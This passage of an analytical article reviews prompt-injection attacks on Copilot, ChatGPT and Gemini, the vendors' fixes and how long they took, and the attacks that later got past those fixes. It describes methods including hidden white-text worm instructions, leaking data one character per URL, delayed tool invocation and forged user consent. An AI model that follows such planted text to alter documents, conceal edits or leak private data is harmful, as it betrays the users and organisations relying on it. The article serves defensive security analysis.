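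Microsoft hasn't explained the repair. TechRadar guesses that Copilot may have new instructions not to discuss its safeguards. Such instructions would slow down later researchers and criminals, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a link from running a prompt.

### The findings side by side

Where only a month or a range of dates is public, the table gives the shortest and longest possible repair times.

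| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Days | Entry point | Channel | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft 365 Copilot** | | | | | | |
| Hidden text in a link | Feb 2024 | July 2024 | 123–181 | Email | Link the user clicks | Not described |
| EchoLeak | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | Email | Picture, through Teams | Payload, plus optional permission limits (reported) |
| CVE-2026-24299 | 16 Oct 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | 140 | Shared document | Font request | Not described |
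| SearchLeak | Unknown | June 2026 | Unknown | Link | Picture, through Bing | Not described |
| ReLeak, code | 29 July–20 Aug 2026 | 17 Sept 2026 | 28–50 | Email | Network access from the sandbox | Channel (reported) |
| ReLeak, files | 29 July–20 Aug 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 83–105 | Email | Link in a saved file | Channel (reported) |
| ReLeak, pictures | 29 July–20 Aug 2026 | 15 Nov 2026 | 87–109 | Email | Picture, through Bing | Channel (reported) |
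| **Consumer Copilot** | | | | | | |
| Reprompt | Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 | 123–183 | Link | Copilot's own web access | Not described |
| CoSnitch | Dec 2025 | Mid-Aug 2026 | About 230–260 | Link or web page | Not described | Not described |

Microsoft completed all the ReLeak repairs faster than the font repair. It may be getting faster, or it may just fix sandbox holes quickly. The CoSnitch repair took about eight months, which suggests that Microsoft is not getting faster, though CoSnitch concerns the consumer product.

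### Which routes stayed closed

Nobody has published another attack through the Teams preview service since May 2025, or through fonts since March 2026. Those repairs seem to have held, although researchers who had an easier way to get data out had little reason to test them again.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June 2026, but by 20 August at the latest Cato had a working attack that again used Bing to carry data out. It is unclear from the published accounts why this was still possible. Microsoft may have repaired the prefilled link or the late safeguard and left the relay alone, or it may have closed one way of making Bing fetch a picture and missed another. Counting from 4 June, somebody had a working variant within 77 days. The public learned of it after 182 days, so measuring by publication dates would more than double the apparent delay.

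Bing's presence on the list also suggests that Microsoft could have done more after EchoLeak, which had shown that data can leave through any permitted domain that fetches outside addresses on request. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft could have checked every domain on the list for such services, as Taler now advises security teams to do. Ravia's article revealed little by printing the list, because every browser that opens Copilot receives it, so a criminal could have made the same check. If Bing's image search could already serve as a relay then, one of the parts needed for an attack was publicly visible for about seventeen months.

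Five of the seven Microsoft 365 findings came after the EchoLeak fix, and between one and three of those five relied on features newer than the fix. The font route depended on a preview that Rehberger first noticed months after the fix. Faisal says that writing files and running code also became ways to get data out as Copilot gained those abilities, but gives no launch dates, so either may be older than the fix. The two Bing attacks used a domain that Microsoft had permitted all along.

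In every case, the model acted on text from a stranger. Email was the entry point for five of the seven findings. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the ReLeak attacks, more than a year after Aim Labs had shown how to get past the classifier. Rehberger doubts that Copilot has adopted the restrictions on web addresses that OpenAI and Google use.

### Layered defence and "too little progress"

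Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells products that protect AI assistants, but the researchers' three working attacks are strong evidence for it.

Microsoft has described its approach as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that an attacker doesn't get through if one fails. In Copilot, these layers include the classifier for incoming text, the filter for outgoing links, the list of permitted domains and the sandbox for code. When EchoLeak became public, a Microsoft spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had dealt with it "before our customers were impacted" and was adding more such protections.

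The layers did make EchoLeak harder. Aim Labs' first version needed a click, its second needed an accepted invitation, and only the third worked without any user action. But layers offer less protection against a patient attacker who can test each one separately, as Aim Labs did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three layers independently stops nine attacks in ten. An attacker who tries blindly gets through once in a thousand attempts, while one who tests the layers separately needs to find only one way past each. If each takes 30 days to find, the first complete attack takes 90 days. When the vendor then repairs one layer, the methods for passing the other two still work, so the next attack takes 30 days.

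Repairs would slow attackers more if each one blocked several attack methods at once. For example, if Copilot couldn't use private files while processing outside email, attackers would need a new approach even if there were still ways to send data out. That restriction would also remove much of what customers pay for, which may be why Microsoft reportedly made its version optional.

Severity scores, which usually run from 0 to 10, don't show clearly whether the later flaws were milder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. SearchLeak scored 6.5 and the font route 5.3, yet Microsoft rated both critical on its own scale. The score for ReLeak's code attack rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. SearchLeak required a click, which limited the attacker, but ReLeak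 removed that requirement within months.

Nobody has shown a criminal using any of these routes, which is Microsoft's best argument. Microsoft said in its EchoLeak advisory that no one had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia writes that Microsoft also confirmed no customers were affected. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the font flaw as not exploited, and Microsoft reported no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak.

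The assurance that no customers were affected is weaker for ReLeak. The subheading of Faisal's article attributes it to Microsoft, but in the article itself, Cato is the company that knows of no affected customers. Cato doesn't run Copilot's servers and would miss most attacks on other companies' customers. Microsoft's assurances are better evidence because it can at least search its own records for suspicious requests through Teams or Bing, although its short public statements don't explain how it checked.

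### More flaws or more searching

The five findings since EchoLeak could mean that Copilot is getting less secure, or equally that more people are attacking it. EchoLeak brought its finders wide publicity, and Varonis, Rubrik and others have since published attacks. Callahan reports that Microsoft's monthly patches for July 2026 covered four Copilot flaws, one of them found by Ofek Levin at Enclave. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists another leak, published on 7 May, so the named attacks are only part of the total.

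Finding flaws has also become easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases for ReLeak, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Rehberger got ideas for his font attack from Copilot, and Varonis got Copilot to explain its own safeguards. If each flaw takes less work to find, the number of findings can rise even while the product improves. But criminals can use the same methods, so easier searching also shortens the time that each repair delays them.

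Ozment and Schechter had this problem with OpenBSD, because they couldn't tell how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. It should be easier to solve for Copilot, because AI agents can repeat a search under nearly the same conditions. Cato or Microsoft could run the same agents against the assistant every three months, with the same budget, and record how long they take to find a way to leak data. If the time keeps growing, successive repairs are making leaks harder to find.

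## The Copilot for Word worm: two fixes and a reworded payload

Nearly all the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot described so far had to get data out of the company, so Microsoft could respond by blocking the route the data took. In 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found an attack on Copilot for Word that changes the document Copilot is writing and leaves a copy of itself inside. The attack doesn't send data anywhere, so Microsoft had no route to block. It tried twice to stop Copilot from following the hidden text, and Måløy got past both fixes within days.

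### How one document infects the next

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee writing a financial report who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised it, and gives the analysis to Copilot as source material. The hidden instructions are in white, eight-point type, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* (2026). Copilot removes the formatting before passing the text to the language model, so the model receives the instructions as ordinary text.

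The instructions have two parts. The first tells Copilot to alter the new report, and in Måløy's demonstration Copilot halved every financial figure. The second tells it to copy the instructions into the report in white type. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026) adds that the text presented this as source tracking and formatting for readability, and that Copilot mentioned neither change to the user. When a colleague later uses the report as a source for another one, the same thing happens, even if nobody has kept the original analysis.

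Måløy calls this an AI worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. An earlier research worm, Morris II, spread between AI email assistants. Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through ordinary documents in a widely used office product. Willison (2026) had often seen hidden white text before, but none designed to copy itself.

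The attack is less automatic than the word "worm" suggests. Smith points out in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that receiving or opening an infected file triggered nothing by itself in the test. Each new infection needs another person to draft or edit with Copilot while the file is in the model's input. That person doesn't have to choose the file, because in Work IQ mode Copilot searches the user's OneDrive for relevant documents and may pick the infected one.

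Smith knows of no public evidence that anyone has used the method against a real organisation. A criminal would gain little from halving figures in a report, but could presumably use the same method to change a payment detail in an invoice.

### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft the usual 90 days before publication and then extended the period twice. Most of the dates come from his own post.

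| Date in 2026 | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Måløy reports the attack, with videos and his exact prompts |
| 31 March | 25 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a fix |
| 3 April | 28 | Microsoft releases a new version of "Edit with Copilot", its first fix |
| 9 April | 34 | Måløy finds that his original wording fails but a modified prompt works, and reports it |
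| 8 June | 94 | At Microsoft's request, Måløy moves publication to 15 July |
| 14 July | 130 | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5, its second fix |
| 15 July | 131 | Måløy reproduces the whole attack on GPT-5.6, the newest model available |
| 28 July | 144 | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

Press accounts such as iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* say that Måløy reworded his prompt in April, but he changed more than a few phrases. According to his timeline, he gave Copilot a new task, manipulating financial figures. Microsoft hasn't explained how the new editing feature blocked the original prompt, but the feature worked like a payload fix because it stopped the attack he had reported and missed a close variant.

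A new variant worked within six days of the April fix, and another within one day of the July upgrade. Cato's researchers had another attack that sent data out through Bing at most 77 days after Microsoft repaired SearchLeak. Microsoft took 28 days to produce the April fix and another 96 days to respond to the April variant.

A criminal would probably have taken longer than these intervals to do the same. Måløy already knew the product well and had a payload that had recently worked, while a criminal would have had to start from a news story. But the dates only show when he tested the fixes, and rewriting the payload may have taken him an hour.

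Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", in a statement that TechRadar reprints. That may be true of the prompts Måløy sent in March. He says he reproduced the attack with every current protection in place, which is compatible with Microsoft's statement because a vendor can address each reported prompt without fixing the vulnerability class. Microsoft also cited its layered defences and advised customers to review what Copilot writes. In June it had conceded that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", according to The Next Web.

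Lis (2026) reported on 18 August, in the Polish article *Copilot w Wordzie miał pomagać w tworzeniu dokumentów. Mógł rozsiewać wirusy*, that the vulnerability class was still open. No later fix is publicly known. Microsoft fixed two other Copilot problems that Måløy reported, one involving planted memories and one involving emails in Outlook.

### Publishing without a complete fix

Måløy explained how the attack works but withheld the exact wording of his prompts and blurred them in his screenshots. He argued that organisations can't reduce a risk they have never heard of, and that saying nothing would have left them just as exposed.

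In the earlier balance of benefits and harms, publication adds no harm for a hosted service if the vendor has already protected everyone. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, but no customer had a complete fix on the day of publication, so D, the added harm, was above zero. Withholding the prompts reduces D, but perhaps not by much. If a skilled person can write a new prompt in a day, withholding Måløy's wording adds only about a day's work for a criminal. The idea of a document that copies its own instructions may be more useful to a criminal than the wording, and the post had to explain that idea to be of any use to defenders.

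Customers gained a warning and some laborious advice. Måløy tells them to distrust documents from outside, check attachments before Copilot uses them and review the results before sharing them. Checking attachments is harder than it sounds, because Word's Document Inspector doesn't detect white text on a white background. Smith suggests making a copy of the document, selecting all the text and setting its colour to automatic.

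Ordinary software could do some of this work. Word stores the colour of every character, so Copilot could discard invisible text before the model reads it and block the model from writing any. An attacker could still put visible instructions on page 60 of an appendix, though a careful reader might notice them. Måløy proposes that each document carry a record of its sources and of the model's edits. This would help a company find every report derived from an infected one, though it wouldn't prevent the infection.

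### Why a filter misses the next wording

Måløy argues that the fixes failed because an AI assistant has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the document is already influencing its judgement. He compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. A second model added as a guard has the same problem. It would also need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects, or it would miss attacks that the protected model can interpret.

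This argument is slightly overstated. A guard that can only output "safe" or "unsafe" cannot halve anyone's figures, so an attacker who influences it has not yet succeeded. The attacker needs a text that the guard labels safe and Copilot still follows. Experiments would have to show whether such texts are hard to write.

There are reasons to expect they aren't. A filter is trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks, and learns whatever features separate them. Suppose Dana's vendor trains one on the boiler quotation, whose hidden paragraph orders the assistant to fetch a tenant's bank details. The filter may learn to recognise the commanding tone, in which case an attacker can reword the same request as a routine payment policy. Honest quotations contain payment policies too, so the filter has to let this one through or block many honest ones.

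The vendor can't simply make the filter stricter. Say the assistants at Dana's firm read 10,000 documents a day, one of which is hostile. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents raises about 100 false alarms a day to catch that one, and staff will soon stop checking the alarms.

Training the assistant's own model on reported attacks has a similar weakness. The model learns to ignore the examples, but it may do so by recognising their style, which Ye and colleagues found influences models more than the label on a passage does. The vendor also can't train it to ignore every instruction in a document, because users sometimes want those followed, such as when they attach a style guide and ask Copilot to apply it.

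A general model upgrade, such as the one Microsoft made in July, is no more reliable a fix. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that models which follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack. A more capable model may be better at both interpreting an attacker's instructions and carrying them out.

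### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The best test of this explanation is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own rules. The designers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but they had usually tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks that had little computing power and weren't adapted to the defence.

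Nasr and colleagues ran each attack as a loop that proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write the next text. In one automated version, a language model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, 160 in all, and the researchers trained it further on the results. In another, a language model rewrote promising texts kept in a pool. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

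The table gives the results of the automated search against defences that the researchers tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents.

| How the defence works | Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Train the model on attacks prepared in advance | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
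| Filter the text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter the text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the task twice and compare the agent's actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

By contrast, attacks from AgentDojo's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Those figures alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

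The filters failed much as Dana's example suggests. Many of the texts that got through weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly contradict the user. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for logging calendar changes. Catching such texts would have meant blocking many more harmless ones. Adding filters didn't solve the problem either, because the attacks could pass several at once and still control the main model.

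The human participants beat every challenge in the competition. On a selected subset, they collectively succeeded in all cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. They also found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting alone.

These percentages are the share of test cases in which an attacker eventually succeeded, not the chance that a single attempt works. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much work each defence adds for an attacker, so we can learn little about delay from their results. Their search also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a criminal attacking Copilot would not have. The MELON result suggests that attackers with less information succeed less often but aren't stopped. A criminal can also subscribe to Copilot and run the same kind of loop on their own documents.

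The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A payload fix stops criminals who copy a published payload and give up when it fails, but it is less likely to stop someone like Måløy or anyone with an automated search.

### When the vendor attacks first

Vendors can run such a loop themselves and retrain their models on what it finds. Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks on past, current and future versions of Gemini, and OpenAI uses a similar loop for its browser agent. A vendor can then find the next wording before a criminal does, without waiting for somebody like Måløy to report it.

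Google's method looks for texts that work against many users. The attacker in its tests doesn't know what private data a conversation contains or exactly what the user has asked. The program therefore improves one text over a set of invented conversations and then tests it on conversations it hasn't seen. Formally, it tries to approximate

x* = arg max E[A(M(u, d, x))]

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data and x is the attacker's text. M is the model's response to all three. A is 1 if that response contains a command that would send the data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E averages A over many requests and kinds of data, so x* is the text with the highest average success rate. Shi and colleagues focus on such texts because an attacker can produce one with few resources and use it on many people at once.

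They found that training on such attacks made Gemini harder to manipulate without noticeably harming its other abilities. Earlier research had often found that this kind of training makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, so the result removes one reason to avoid it. However, they don't consider the training sufficient by itself and recommend further protection outside the model.

Seven people worked on both papers, so the two don't represent opposing camps. MetaSecAlign learned from attacks prepared in advance, whereas Google's loop keeps producing new ones aimed at the current model. Nasr and colleagues note that a related approach has worked in image recognition, where models became more robust when their developers generated attacks during training. The protection covered only the kinds of attack used in that training.

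Retraining could also make outside reports more valuable. A vendor could generate thousands of variants of Måløy's prompt and train on all of them, so that one report protects against more than one wording. Microsoft hasn't said whether it did this before either fix. If it did, Måløy's results suggest that the variants didn't cover enough wordings.

Google used its findings to improve the Gemini 2.5 generation, but attacks on it still often succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the public contest to hijack 13 models. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in more than 90% of its test cases against the same model, even when it was protected by Google's commercial filter, Model Armor.

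Still, only 0.5% of attempts against the best model in that contest succeeded. Such low rates are therefore achievable, but the results don't show how much of the difference came from training against attacks.

### What 200 attempts do to a 1% success rate

Suppose a vendor's retraining cuts the chance that an attack works from 50% to 1% per attempt. How much this helps depends on how often the attacker can try. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

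P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

| Chance per attempt | P with 1 attempt | P with 200 attempts | Expected successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% | 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 87% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.2 |

After the retraining, a single attempt is fifty times less likely to succeed, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts still has an 87% chance of at least one success. Even odds take only 69 attempts. To keep the chance of a success in 200 attempts below 1%, the vendor would need to reduce the success rate to about 0.005% per attempt, or one in 20,000. Two hundred attempts is a modest number, since participants in the contest averaged nearly 590 each over three weeks.

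The last column looks better for the vendor. If a criminal sends one email to each of 200 landlords, the retraining reduces the expected number of stolen mailboxes from 100 to 2. At an invented £20 per mailbox, the criminal's income drops from £2,000 to £40, slightly more than the £30 an hour that the criminal in the earlier example thought their time was worth. A 1% success rate may therefore make mass fraud unprofitable while giving little protection to a particular person an attacker badly wants to rob.

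All this assumes that the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. The 1% success rate could mean that one text in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who sent the same text 200 times would then have only a 1% chance of succeeding, while one who sent 200 different texts would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Some users may also have settings that make an attack impossible, however many times it is tried.

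Attempts also depend on one another in ways that favour the attacker. People and programs learn from failed attempts, so the two-hundredth is usually better than the first. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker did poorly against one defence, Data Sentinel, until it found a few texts that partly worked, and then it improved quickly.

An attacker can also make all 200 attempts in their own account and send victims only the text that worked. If that text works as reliably for everyone else, its success rate against victims is far above 1%. The victims' security teams never see the failures, although the vendor might notice them in its logs and block the account.

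A worm depends more heavily on the success rate, because the attacker isn't there to rewrite the text between documents. Suppose people use each infected report as a source for three later drafts. The worm then grows only if the hidden text works more than one time in three. If it works half the time, each report infects 1.5 others on average, and starting from one report, the tenth round produces about 58 new infected reports. At 1%, each report infects 0.03 others on average, and the worm soon dies out.

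A payload fix can have the same effect, because all copies of a worm carry much the same wording and Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. If a criminal had released Måløy's original worm in March, the April fix would probably have stopped it from spreading through "Edit with Copilot". But by 9 April, a criminal with Måløy's skill could have released another worm.

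## ChatGPT and Gemini: closing a route and finding another

Both of Microsoft's fixes for the Word worm failed against a new prompt. Restricting what an assistant may do should hold up better against rewording. In 2025, OpenAI restricted which web addresses ChatGPT could open, and Google restricted when Gemini could act on text it had read. In each case, a researcher who had helped find the original flaw later got past the new restriction.

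### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a mode in which ChatGPT spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and then writes a report. Users can also give it access to their email. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company's researchers Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly used a single email to make Deep Research leak personal data. The email looked like an ordinary message about a staff restructuring. It contained instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox, then open a web address that ended with those details. The victim only had to ask Deep Research to look into the day's emails.

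In EchoLeak the victim's browser sent the data out, but here OpenAI's servers made the request, so the victim's employer couldn't spot it on the company network. ChatGPT already restricted where it could load images from, but Babo and Nakibly found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

The agent at first refused a plain instruction to send the data out, as well as several disguised versions. When an address looked suspicious, the agent searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers asked the agent what tools it had and studied the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. They then named the browsing tool in their email and told the agent to keep trying if a request failed. This worked some of the time, though the agent sometimes left out the data. Finally, they told it to encode the data first, claiming this was for security, and the attack then succeeded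 in every repeated test. Radware doesn't say how many tests there were.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, about seven weeks after the first report, without telling the researchers. It marked the flaw as resolved on 3 September, 77 days after that report.

After the repair, ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it, and would not add anything to the end, even when an email contained instructions to do so. This channel fix blocked every attack that relied on attaching data to an address. But ChatGPT could still open addresses that an attacker had written and choose between them.

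Babo's next attack exploited that choice. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contains a ready-made web address for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT spells out the secret by opening these addresses in order, and the attacker reads the sequence in the server's log. To keep the characters in order, Babo added a separate set of addresses for each position, so an "a" in third place has a different address from an "a" in seventh.

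Rehberger had described the idea at least two years earlier, in 2023, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) had demonstrated a character-by-character leak from ChatGPT and predicted a "cat and mouse game" between OpenAI and attackers. OpenAI could have tested its fix against this known trick before release.

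Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. Babo published the attack on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware doesn't say what the December fix changed.

### How much one address can carry

If ChatGPT can only choose one of N fixed addresses, each request carries at most

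log₂ N bits

of information. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space, N is 37 and a request carries about 5.2 bits. That is one character, without capitals or punctuation. ShadowLeak had sent a full name and home address in a single request.

Suppose an attacker wants the bank details of one of Dana's tenants, which in Britain are a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number. ShadowLeak's method would need one request, and ZombieAgent's would need 14, one for each digit. The 2024 paper found that ChatGPT would open only ten addresses per prompt. Radware gives no limit or speed for its own attack, but if the ten-address limit still applied, stealing the bank details would take two prompts and stealing a 2,000-character email would take 200. The repair therefore did much more to protect long documents than to protect passwords, login codes and account numbers.

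An attacker who can leak only a little data at a time can make up for it by keeping the leak going. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connector (a link to a service such as Gmail) in the same chat. Babo found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then a connector. A file that the victim shared once could plant a rule in ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email and obey it before answering any message. ChatGPT could then leak a little more each time the victim used it. This version required more from the victim than the basic attack, because the victim had to upload the attacker's file.

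### From calendar invitations to phone notifications

The attack on Gemini was meant to make the assistant take actions as well as leak data. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about their schedule. The instructions could make Gemini delete events, leak the user's emails through the browser, stream video of the user over Zoom, or open the windows and turn on the boiler in a flat with connected appliances.

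Google already stopped text in an invitation from immediately triggering an unrelated tool, such as the one that controls a user's home. The researchers got around this with delayed tool invocation, a technique Rehberger had published. They hid instructions for Gemini to open the windows the next time the user said something like "thanks", so the action seemed to follow from the user's own message.

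According to the blog phantomcorgi, the researchers reported the attack on 22 February 2025, Google had defences in place by June, and the researchers published their work on 6 August. Meanwhile, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach had started testing the defences. The table draws on his results in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) and on Google's description of Gemini's protections (2025).

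| Google's defence | What happened in Yair's tests |
|---|---|
| Text that Gemini reads cannot immediately set off an unrelated tool | Yair reported no direct way past it |
| A later "yes" or "thanks" cannot trigger an action planted earlier | Failed |
| Gemini opens only sites that Google's Safe Browsing service rates as safe, and no addresses with added parameters | Yair got past it with a redirect |
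| Gemini does not display pictures from outside addresses | Yair did not report a test |
| Gemini removes suspicious links from its answers | Yair did not report a test |

Yair attacked Gemini through phone notifications. On Android, Gemini can read out messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, so anyone who can make a notification appear on the phone can give Gemini text to read. His earlier wording, with small adjustments, made Gemini follow instructions in a notification, but the old delaying trick failed in every attempt.

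He then noticed that Gemini would open the windows if it first asked the user's permission and the user said yes. From this he inferred that Google's check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply. To satisfy the check, he needed Gemini to ask permission in a way the user wouldn't understand. In one version Gemini asked in Chinese and then added a harmless question in English. In another, the real question was the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. A driver who heard only "are you there?" would naturally answer yes.

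This flaw was in a fix that asks the user for permission. Such a fix protects users only if the question they are asked is the one the software records them as answering. Gemini worded the question itself while under the attacker's influence. Google could avoid this by having ordinary software word the question and read it aloud in the user's language.

The forged consent also let Yair make Gemini save false memories and schedule recurring tasks, including one that read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. The team had failed to do either in its earlier research, before the repair, apparently because Google guarded those features more strictly.

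Yair reported the new attack on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed 89 days later, on 14 November, that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. SafeBreach published its findings on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack. The classifier fix targets the payload, so a new wording may get past it. Neither company has said whether Google also repaired the consent check.

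In January 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported another attack through a calendar invitation, in which the security company Miggo extracted private meeting details through Gemini. Google had fixed the flaw by then. In April 2026 Google wrote that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

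### Opening only addresses that are already public

Yair got past the Safe Browsing check because it rates whole sites. He found that Google rates almost any site as safe once it has hosted harmless pages for a while, so an attacker can set up such a site and later have it redirect visitors. In his demonstration, the redirect opened Zoom and put the victim on a live video call. He simulated the site's change by pointing SafeBreach's domain at a local server on the test phone, so he did not show how long Google would keep rating a site as safe after it really began redirecting visitors.

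Several cases collected by Willison show other weaknesses in lists of trusted sites. The email program Superhuman allowed pictures from a Google domain, but Google Forms, on the same domain, stores any text sent to it in a web address. Researchers bought an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact Anthropic's servers, so an attacker's instructions could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

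OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published on 28 January, explains the rule. A separate program called a crawler records the addresses it finds on the public web, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded it. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or ChatGPT warns the user and asks for approval.

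Suppose the boiler quotation contains an instruction for ChatGPT to open an address ending in the tenant's 14 digits. The attacker doesn't know the digits, so nobody has published that address. The crawler therefore hasn't recorded it, and ChatGPT won't open it automatically. The attacker could try to publish every possible address in advance. The next table shows how many addresses the crawler would have to record, assuming the requests arrive in order.

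| Digits sent per request | Public addresses needed | Requests for 14 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 100 | 7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 million | 2 |
| 14 | 100 trillion | 1 |

An attacker can't meet the requirement in the last row, so the rule prevents them from sending all the details at once. The first row is easy to meet because it takes only ten ordinary pages. Embrace The Red points out that many blogs probably already have the 36 public pages needed for letters and digits, and that an attacker could give the model a code that uses thousands of such pages. Some secrets are also very short. To find out whether a mailbox contains a letter from a divorce lawyer, an attacker needs only two public web addresses, one for yes and one for no.

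Rehberger suggests that OpenAI stop an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or have it reuse a stored copy of the page. Either change would interfere with a simple alphabet of one address per digit, since account numbers usually contain repeated digits. Both would do less against ZombieAgent's method, which uses a separate set of ten addresses for each position in the number. To steal 14 digits this way, the attacker would need 140 public pages instead of ten.

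A similar rule in Anthropic's Claude had a larger gap. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that came from its search tool, and it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages. OpenAI's rule would have made this site much harder to use, because OpenAI's crawler would need to have already recorded a page for every partial name.

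Google's published check is looser and depends on a site's reputation, although Gemini also refuses to open addresses with added parameters, which has a similar purpose to OpenAI's rule. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes why such a limit was necessary. Even after Google had restricted pictures and ordinary links, Gemini's browsing tool could still send a user's saved information and location to an attacker as part of an address. Before ShadowLeak, OpenAI had left the same kind of gap by restricting pictures but not the pages the agent opened.

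Rehberger doubts that every developer at OpenAI will know about the new rule and apply it. He has reason to, because an earlier check on picture addresses was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI says the check now covers page visits in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. The rule applies only to data inside an address, so it would not have prevented the Claude Cowork upload.

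The rule interrupts users. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT requests confirmation for every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*. Too many warnings can teach people to approve them without reading, which OpenAI gives as an argument against strict lists of trusted sites.

### Lockdown Mode

Users who don't want to accept the remaining leakage can turn on Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting. OpenAI introduced it for its Enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker's server therefore receives nothing, even if ChatGPT follows an injected instruction to open public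 addresses that each stand for a letter.

Lockdown Mode disables or limits many ChatGPT features. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, Deep Research stops working, as does agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, it may not show pictures in ordinary answers, and its search results may be out of date. On personal accounts, the mode also stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or making changes to them when this conflicts with the mode's protections. Dana could still upload the boiler quotation and ask for a summary, but she could not have Deep Research compare it with current prices and the old quotations in her mailbox.

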